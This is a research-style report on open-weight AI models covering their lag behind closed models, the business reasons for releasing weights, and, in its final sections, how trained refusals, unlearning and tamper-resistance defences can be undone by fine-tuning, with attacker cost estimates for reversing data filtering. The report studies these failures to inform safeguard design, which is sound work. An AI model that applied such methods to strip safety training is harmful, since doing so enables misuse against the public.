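### The choice of skills

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and researchers disagree about how long open models took to match it. On the Progress Index, Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind closed models at its release in January 2025, exactly the time since o1-preview came out. Using different benchmarks, Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took eight and a half months, until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, no open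 model had matched o1-preview after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025).

Open models seem to be further behind in some fields than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

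A developer that chooses its own benchmarks can make the lag look close to zero. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12. Raschka puts K3's lag at 95 days.

### Models that closed developers have not released

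Nearly all these estimates measure the gap from the date a closed model goes on sale, although its developer may have had it for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues say GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Fable 5 came out.

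Amazon's open-weight model Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5's release. Adding the 114 days makes 289, or about nine and a half months. That overstates the gap, because Amazon must also have finished Ergo before publishing it. The starting date for an open model is also debatable. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October, but the model was closed until Moonshot published the weights 12 days later.

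Only models on sale matter to a buyer, who can measure the lag from the closed model's release. A government that wants to know how soon everyone will have an ability that now exists in one laboratory should add the time before the closed model is released.

### Who makes the leading open-weight models

Meta made the best open-weight models until late 2024. Its largest Llama 3.1 model came out in July 2024, 71 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. DeepSeek then took the lead with V3 in December and R1 in January 2025, and by that summer Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had roughly caught up with it.

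The lead has since passed quickly between Chinese companies. In one week of April 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi released the three best open-weight models, and Moonshot and Xiaomi tied for first place. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led in June. Moonshot regained the lead in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, almost four times as many as GLM-5.3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 after further fine-tuning. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it can handle a million tokens at once.

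American companies also publish weights, but not of models this strong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, five points below a model that Alibaba had published less than two weeks earlier. The best American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026.

| On 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Score on the Progress Index | Time since a closed model reached that score |
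|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | 177 days |

Models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach the level of the frontier within a year, as Epoch AI estimated in August 2025.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Open models catch up with closed ones faster now than they did in 2023 and 2024. Cloutier and colleagues found that each catch-up takes about half as long as the last, based on three measurements. Open models took well over a year to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

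The halving of the lag depends partly on the choice of Opus 4.5, which they regard as the first reliable agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out around the same time and scored higher on their tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Measured against GPT-5.2, the lag fell much less, from eight and a half months to six.

Other estimates from the summer of 2026 also suggest that the gap is shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell to four to seven months, from six to ten months for most of 2025. After Kimi K3 was announced, Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* suggested that the lag, which people had put at six to nine months, was now perhaps three to five. A Mozilla report estimated that Chinese models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

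Some series show opposite trends in the lag because they start at different points. Yaroslavvb's figures show it falling from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, the longest on record, to between 2 and 3.5 months for recent leading models. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1, only a month after V3, and has grown since.

The lag is still shrinking only if open developers' scores reflect real ability at least as well as they did a year ago, and if these developers can keep finding out how closed models work with fewer chips and despite stronger defences against distillation. Chinese companies released little of note for two months after Kimi K3, which critics took as a sign that the defences were working. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro proves them wrong. It is too early to tell, because the model's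 developer, Moonshot, could have trained it on data collected before the defences went up.

If the lag has held steady, open developers must have sped up along with closed ones. On Epoch's index, the closed frontier rose about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It rose another 15 in less than seven months, to the 174 points that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported for Fable 5.2 in November. These figures are approximate because Epoch revises old scores as it adds tests, but the frontier seems to be rising about twice as fast as before.

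So far, the leading open developers appear to have kept up. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days at release, the shortest lag among the major models that Raschka describes. In July, AISI had warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model did about as well on three new simulated networks as a leading closed model from June. That is a lag of about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

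At this pace, a lag of a few months means a larger gap in ability than it used to. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when it launched in October, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The best earlier open model had been 12 points behind. By 4 December, after new closed releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

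The lag could still be growing if public tests overstate open models' abilities more each year, or if closed laboratories are improving fastest with models they haven't released. Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of growth because it compares a period of almost three years with one of five months. The private benchmarks are better evidence, but their results predate Kimi K3. The lag has fallen since 2023 but has shown no clear direction since R1. It is probably three to six months on general public tests and longer on private ones.

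## Why companies release weights, and why some stop

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot charge much for the model itself, because competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running it. That leaves little to pay for training, which the developer alone funds. To keep releasing models, the developer needs another business that benefits from them, or investors who will cover the losses.

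### Selling what goes with the model

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink, so that making one cheaper raises demand for the other. A language model's complements include the chips it runs on, the cloud computing that hosts it, and the apps and advertising around it. A company that sells one of these can profit by giving away a model that a rival charges for.

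Suppose 1,000 businesses could use an AI assistant, which requires a model and the computing to run it. The most each would pay for both is spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month. A cloud company charges $40 for computing that costs it $20 to supply, and a closed developer charges $30 for its model. The cloud company then considers publishing an equally good model.

| Per month | With the closed model | With the free model |
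|---|---|---|
| Price of model and computing together | $70 | $40 |
| Businesses that buy | 300 | 600 |
| Cloud company's profit on computing | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Closed developer's revenue | $9,000 | $0 |

Release would raise the cloud company's profit by $6,000 a month, so it is worthwhile if the model costs less than that to develop. But this assumes that the company supplies all the computing. If it supplied only half, it would gain $3,000, and competing clouds that had spent nothing on the model would gain the other $3,000. The gain would shrink further if the closed developer cut its price or improved its model. Giving models away therefore makes most sense for a company that dominates the market for a complement, such as computing.

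Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, comes closest to this. It publishes its own Nemotron models, and in the summer of 2026 it led the opposition to a US ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to the news site KrASIA. A chip maker can benefit from popular open models whoever trained them. Nvidia would also have less bargaining power if a few closed laboratories bought most of its chips. Its own models don't have to be the best for it to benefit. On a private programming test by Amazon, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 65 per cent for Amazon's Ergo.

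Amazon (2026) says it published Ergo because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Amazon also sells computing, and its cloud service runs Ergo at more than 400 tokens a second. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that a faster mode, still in limited preview, reaches 2,200 on Amazon's own chips. Amazon optimised the model for those chips, and according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), it was unclear how easily others could run it at first. Customers can take the weights elsewhere, but they may get a slower service.

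### Developers, recruits and customers abroad

Release also attracts developers. A programmer who builds on one family of models learns its quirks and writes tools for it that others can use. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. In March 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site's own count was over 150,000 by August. These numbers indicate popularity, not income, since the people who modify Qwen usually owe Alibaba nothing. Alibaba earns money when they rent its cloud to run the modified models.

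Companies also release weights to help recruit researchers, many of whom want other people to read and use their work. A closed laboratory often can't allow that. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that publishing earned a company respect and helped it attract talent, and that any lead protected by secrecy would be temporary. Evidence that openness helps recruitment is hard to find beyond what executives say. High pay also attracts researchers. In 2025, Meta hired leading researchers with very large pay offers while becoming less committed to openness.

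A company that enters the market late has few paying customers, so it has less to lose by releasing its weights. Chinese developers were in this position when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the US government restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that many of them initially built on Meta's open models. By publishing their own models, they reached users abroad who would probably never have signed up for an unknown Chinese service. As a developer gains paying customers, it has more revenue to lose by giving its model away.

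Open weights can also win the trust of foreign customers, who can keep their data on their own machines and do not risk the sudden loss of access that Anthropic's customers suffered in June 2026. Analysts at theCUBE Research give open weights eight out of ten for both control over data and control over daily operations. They add that a customer without the skill to run a model has to hire a managed service, which makes the customer dependent on a provider again.

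Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, doubts that open weights make foreign customers independent. It compares the weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies once sold to developing countries. Customers who bought the cheap equipment then depended on the supplier for everything that went with it. Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power over its network, and needed a second Chinese supplier to do so. The comparison probably overstates the danger from the weights alone, because a customer can run a Chinese model on American hardware and replace it far more easily than a national telephone network. It applies better to a government that buys Chinese chips, data centres and software along with the model.

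### A formal model of the choice

Xu and colleagues analyse how open a developer should be when it expects a competitor. Their economic model covers two periods and three companies. The incumbent developer sets a fee for using its language model and chooses how much information and how many tools to publish. A deployer, such as a company that makes programming software, pays the fee and spends money adapting the model for its own users. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model, and the deployer either stays or switches.

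Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt straight away, which increases its use. It also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt later, because the deployer can reuse what the incumbent published. Experience, by contrast, favours the incumbent, because the deployer learns about the incumbent's model by working with it, and in the basic version of the analysis none of this knowledge carries over to another model.

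An example with invented numbers shows how these effects interact. Suppose adapting either model from scratch in the second period would cost 10, but full openness by the incumbent would cut the cost of adapting the entrant's model to 6. Fees and quality are otherwise equal.

- If experience reduces the cost of adapting the incumbent's model only to 9, the incumbent would have to hide almost everything to keep the deployer. It does better to publish everything, charge a high fee now and let the deployer leave.
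- If experience reduces the cost to 7, the incumbent can keep the deployer by publishing less, so that the entrant's model also costs at least 7 to adapt.
- If a low fee leads to so much use that the cost falls to 6.2, the incumbent can publish nearly everything and still keep the deployer.

Xu and colleagues call these strategies Harvest, Defend and Dominate.

| Strategy | Strength of learning from use | Fee in the first period | Openness | Deployer's later choice |
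|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | Switches |
| Defend | Stronger | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Dominate | Strongest | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

The best level of openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger, so a law requiring full openness can backfire. Under such a law, an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the deployer and has no reason to charge a low fee. It raises the fee, and the deployer may then adapt the model less. Welfare falls if this loss exceeds the later benefit of an easier switch. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap, and find that it can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to the new model. A subsidy for using models can also do harm, because the incumbent may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less.

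*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) also models a developer that can choose any degree of openness, and adds official guidelines on what counts as open. It cites an earlier finding that partial openness can leave developers, the companies that fine-tune their models, and consumers all worse off than no openness.

The analysis by Xu and colleagues fits companies that sell access to a model. It fits free downloads less well, because weights under the MIT licence are free to use and a developer cannot easily combine full openness with a high price. It also leaves out income from chips or advertising and holds model quality fixed. It can help explain how OpenAI or Alibaba sets prices and decides which tools to publish, but not why Nvidia gives models away.

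### Meta's changes of course

Meta makes its money from advertising. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg published an essay on why openness suited the company. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), he argued that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's model in the same way. He also hoped Llama would become a standard, so that outside developers would improve it and make it cheaper to run, and Meta could use their work. Meta's licence required its largest competitors to get permission to use the model.

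Llama became very popular, but by early 2025 Chinese developers who had started with it were publishing better models than Meta's. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without releasing the weights. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reported that selected partners would get access through an API and that Meta might open later versions.

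Safety may have influenced this decision, but Meta's commercial position had also changed. Offering an API was a step towards selling access to models, a business Zuckerberg had said Meta did not rely on. The largest American technology companies were also under pressure to show that their huge spending on AI would pay off. The usual commercial argument against release, as Fortune describes it, is that rivals can copy or fine-tune a company's core technology, or turn it into a cheap commodity. That argument is stronger for a company that wants to sell the technology.

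Four months later Meta partly reversed course. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a permissive licence (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). It also planned to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026), and more open-weight models were to follow soon (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's.

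The essay also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". A company behind the frontier has more to gain from this principle than one in the lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended distillation similarly in July. Anthropic, which has much more to lose from distillation, wrote that its concern about Chinese models was that authoritarian states could use them for military superiority or repression, whether or not the weights were open. Each company's position matches its commercial interests, which is a reason to check its arguments but does not refute them.

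By December, Amazon's comparison of open-weight models included one called Muse Spark Open, so Meta seems to have kept its promise. The model solved 28 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's private programming test, compared with 65 per cent for Ergo and 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Meta probably lost few sales by releasing a model at that level.

### Keeping the best model and publishing another

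OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 and then kept the weights of its later language models private for almost six years. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the company's approach was not its highest priority.

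OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Both reasoned nearly as well as o4-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI was already selling, according to the annual review State of AI (not OpenRouter's study of the same name). Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, and customers who wanted its best model still had to pay. The open models gave OpenAI something to offer organisations that could not send their data to an outside service, and gave American developers an alternative to Chinese models. Releasing them posed little risk to OpenAI's main business, since people could already download models about as good from Alibaba and others.

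Alibaba divided its models in much the same way. It released the weights of many Qwen models but long kept its flagship Max models closed, as the Washington think tank Atlantic Council notes. The free models attract developers, some of whom then pay for the best model or for Alibaba's cloud.

Mistral has no large cloud or advertising business to support its models. Its first releases, in 2023, were free for any use, but in February 2024 it withheld the weights of its new flagship, Mistral Large, and sold access through its own service and Microsoft's cloud. It has since returned to publishing large models, and Amazon's comparison lists Mistral Large 4 as open-weight. Mistral can charge companies for installing and adapting a model on their own machines, which appeals to European customers wary of American and Chinese suppliers. It also depends on investors, and in September 2025 it raised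 €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

### Who pays for the Chinese models

The leading Chinese developers get their money from different sources. Alibaba can pay for Qwen with income from its online shops and cloud business. It also became a major shareholder in Moonshot in 2024, so a company that sells computing has helped fund two of the main families of open-weight models. DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund. High-Flyer paid for its early models, so DeepSeek did not have to show outside investors a profit.

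In March 2025 DeepSeek reported that the tokens its service had processed in one day would have brought in $562,027 at R1's full price, while renting the necessary chips would have cost $87,072. Actual revenue was much lower, because the website and app were free, the older V3 model was cheaper and prices fell at night. The cost figure also leaves out research, training and salaries. The figures suggest that an open developer can make money by hosting its own model efficiently, but they don't show that hosting can pay for developing the next one.

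Z.ai had to disclose more because it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. For 2024, its prospectus reported revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) and research spending of about 2.2 billion yuan, seven times as much. In the first half of 2025, about 85 per cent of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. A free download works as a demonstration for such a company, since customers who like the model may pay for help using it. These figures predate the success of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so they show how Z.ai paid for its earlier models but not whether it makes money now.

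Developers have also found ways to keep some of the income from hosting. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. The security review in GLM-5.3's licence gives Z.ai some influence over the large hosts best able to undercut it.

Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, consider the developers' motives together with those of the Chinese state. They find five factors that reinforce one another, among them cheaper training through distillation and efficient design, international prestige, and a wish to undermine the revenue of American laboratories. The last resembles the example above, in which a cloud company took $9,000 a month from its rival. But undermining a rival's revenue does not by itself earn money, so a private company also needs a complement to sell or a patient backer. A government might accept the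 loss for strategic reasons.

### Can release at the frontier last?

The case against open-weight models staying competitive is that each generation of leading models costs more to train, weights earn little directly, and investors and parent companies will not cover growing losses forever. On this view, developers will either stop publishing their best models or fall further behind. Meta closed its models just as it was trying to return to the frontier, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its strongest ones. A May 2026 blog post, *Open weights are quietly closing up*, argued that people could no longer assume that competitive open-weight models would keep appearing.

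But Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and Amazon published those of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, in December. Reflection AI, a new entrant that presents itself as an American open laboratory, had already raised $2 billion from investors including Nvidia in October 2025. Some companies and investors have so far been willing to fund the publication of frontier models, though this doesn't prove that it is profitable.

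One reply to the argument is that an open developer does not have to match the leader's spending, because it can learn from published research and the leader's product and avoid some of the failed experiments. Kotasthane and colleagues' first factor, cheaper training, is an example. This reply is weaker if the new defences against distillation work, or if the most important advances become harder for outsiders to see.

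A better reply is that income from complements grows with the use of AI. A chip maker or cloud company whose sales double can afford to give away a more expensive model. But it needs only a model good enough to increase demand for its product, and it gains nearly as much when someone else pays for the training. Nvidia will therefore probably remain interested in open models, but that interest doesn't require it to publish one that matches the best closed models.

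Developers can also publish each model after a delay, once they have earned what they can from selling access. Open-weight models would then keep appearing even if no company could afford to give away its newest. The lag would depend partly on how long developers chose to wait. Moonshot waited 12 days, but a company with more paying customers would have reason to wait longer.

The argument from costs is most convincing for independent companies whose main product is the model. They can keep releasing weights while investors expect a later return, but they have the strongest reasons to delay or restrict releases once customers are willing to pay. Companies with a large complementary business can keep releasing weights for much longer.

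Governments could end release for reasons unrelated to profit. In July 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including by banning their public release, according to a Reuters report described in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through an API. Under such rules, a Chinese company might be able to sell access to a model whose weights it could not publish.

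The same month, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft was a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open-weight models. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is not restricting open models now but is making clear that it can. On either view, start-ups and research institutions abroad that rely on Chinese models have a supplier whose plans could change at short notice. They could keep running the copies they have already downloaded, but these would become outdated within months without new versions.

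## Irreversibility, and safeguards that survive release

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can make the model closed again afterwards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, produced the framework together.

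### What release makes permanent

After a release, the developer can delete the files from its own page, ask other sites to do the same and publish a corrected version. These steps make the old model harder to find but don't erase the copies people already have, and one copy is enough to put the model back into circulation. Meta's takedown requests in 2023 removed at least one copy of LLaMA but didn't stop its spread. In practice, a release becomes irreversible once someone willing to share the files has downloaded them.

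A published model never becomes less capable than it was on the day of release, even as it falls behind the frontier. It may become more capable, because other people can fine-tune it or connect it to better tools. Any safety test before release therefore measures only the minimum the model will be able to do. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test a year later and withdraw the model if the result is worse. Waiting is easier to correct than publishing, since a developer who waits can still publish next month and loses only a month of the benefits.

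Engineers have looked for ways to release a model while keeping some control over it. Casper and colleagues describe three: keeping some of the model's layers on the developer's server, tying the model to secure hardware, and encrypting it so that it works only on inputs the developer has processed. All three are still impractical for large models. Splitting a model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Existing encryption methods work only on models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than leading models have. Users of such a system could not run the whole model independently, so distributing a model this way would not be an open-weight release in the usual sense.

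### What publication removes

Closed services protect their models with several layers of safeguards, and most of these are outside the weights.

| Safeguard | In a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer can identify customers and ban them | Anyone can run a copy anonymously |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate software blocks dangerous text | Users can leave the filter out |
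| Monitoring | The developer can spot suspicious patterns across many requests | Nobody sees what happens on private machines |
| Labels on generated content | The service can add a hidden mark | Users can skip or remove it |
| Patches | A correction reaches every customer | A correction reaches those who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | Access ends | Only the official download ends |
| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | They come with every copy, but others can train them away |
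| Missing knowledge | Part of the weights | It stays missing until someone supplies it |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can restore the first few safeguards for its own customers. This matters most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced actors will probably account for most misuse of frontier open-weight models. But customers can move to a less careful host, and models that run on a consumer graphics card are only about a year behind the frontier.

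The only safeguards that come with every copy of a released model are those built into its weights. How much they protect depends on their tamper resistance, meaning how well they survive further training or editing by others.

### Trained refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it after it has acquired most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds but leaves that knowledge largely in place, so a little more training can undo the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of language models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

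*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) measured how widespread the weakness is. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general exam, because a badly damaged model may agree to everything but give useless answers. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

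Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may find that it refuses fewer harmful requests than before, but may not notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 such defences and found two broad strategies. "Anchoring" is meant to stop harmful training from having any effect. "Self-destruction" lets the training work but is meant to make the model lose its general abilities at the same time, so that it is useless to the attacker.

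Several defences of both kinds simulate an attack while the developer is still training the model. In simplified form they minimise

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

where θ stands for the weights, L_align is the ordinary loss for being safe and useful, and θ′ stands for the weights after a short simulated attack. For anchoring, the penalty R is large if the attacked model has become harmful. For self-destruction, it is large if the attacked model still does harmless tasks well. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

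The developer has to choose the simulated attack before release, but the attacker sees the finished model and then decides how much effort to spend. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models by letting the harmful training run on, with three settings for each pairing of defence and model. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale from 0 to 1. On one model, in the harshest setting, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability.

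Claims that a safeguard is durable need outside testing. Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps at best. Hossain and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to researchers choosing different attacks and measures of success. A defence that withstands the attack its designers had in mind can still fail against a slightly different one.

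### Unlearning

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge from a finished model while preserving everything else. One common method, RMU, trains the model on a set of dangerous text and a set of harmless text. It pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on the dangerous text and keeps it unchanged on the harmless text.

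A model can do very badly on a subject after unlearning and still relearn it quickly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on medical text, its loss fell steeply almost at once, which suggests that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it. Unlearning methods that resist fine-tuning for longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge, according to Casper and colleagues.

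### Leaving dangerous text out of training

If knowledge is hard to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in the text they learned from.

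The filtering targeted biology that overlaps with bioweapons research but is harmless in itself. The first filter searched every document for a list of technical terms and flagged those with two or more, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A second filter, a small language model, could then check the flagged documents and restore those without the targeted material. One version of the training data left out every document the first filter flagged. Another also used the second filter in the final stage of training, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

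O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the standard multiple-choice test for this kind of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, when random guessing should get 25. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version without answer choices.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without answer choices, and their scores on general subjects did not fall. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

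Filtering is ten times better than the earlier defences, but it still offers little protection in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expected the text to be the main obstacle. The harmless research materials they used had cost over $200,000 to make, and they thought that collecting dangerous material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Nobody has measured this well. If they are right, filtering protects mainly against people who have computers but lack the expertise to assemble the text.

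### Attempts to repeat and improve the result

Later experiments confirm that filtering can be selective. Rathi and Radford removed medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, which preserved more knowledge of related biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with the size of the model. Surprisingly, the filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, perhaps because it only had to recognise that a subject was unfamiliar.

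Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made the model actively worse at the forbidden subject while it was learning everything else. An ordinary training step lowers the loss L:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step on the removed medical documents with the sign reversed, which made the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text each protected model needed to match an unprotected one.

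| Defence, in a model with about 1 billion weights | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Word-level filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with reversed steps | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Two million tokens is about as much text as fifteen novels, or 0.01 per cent of the model's training data. The improvement is large, but the cost to an attacker is still trivial. The amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted their model as having caught up when it predicted the wording of medical articles equally well, which it could do without being able to answer difficult questions correctly.

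Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on models that predict protein sequences. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and some already leave viral data out of training as a precaution. When a model was trained without viral proteins, making it larger produced only 36 per cent of the usual improvement on one viral task, but 99 per cent on the equivalent task for other proteins. Given relevant data, about $80 of computing restored the lost performance even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

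The most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance* is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which uses the earlier paper's own published models. The filtered model's advantage disappeared or reversed when the testers changed how they ran the comparison. In one version, the filtered model reached 69.3 per cent accuracy on the material it was relearning, against 68.9 for the unfiltered model. The test was small, with 293 training updates and three runs per model, and on new questions the filtered model still trailed by 54 per cent to 60. The paper gives good reason to doubt that the absence of information from a model can by itself guarantee slow relearning, but it does not show that filtering is useless.

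Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation that found that the filtering applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They add that developers often don't report how much text they removed or how much computing they used for filtering, which makes it hard to compare attempts.

### What a filtered model can still do

A model that has not learned a subject can still answer questions about it using text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the supplied text, but no defence or combination of defences held up when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

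How much this matters depends on the user. Someone who can find the right paper could often read it without a model's help. But experts search better than beginners, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether a model without the background knowledge uses what it finds equally well. That question is more pressing when the model is an agent that can search the web.

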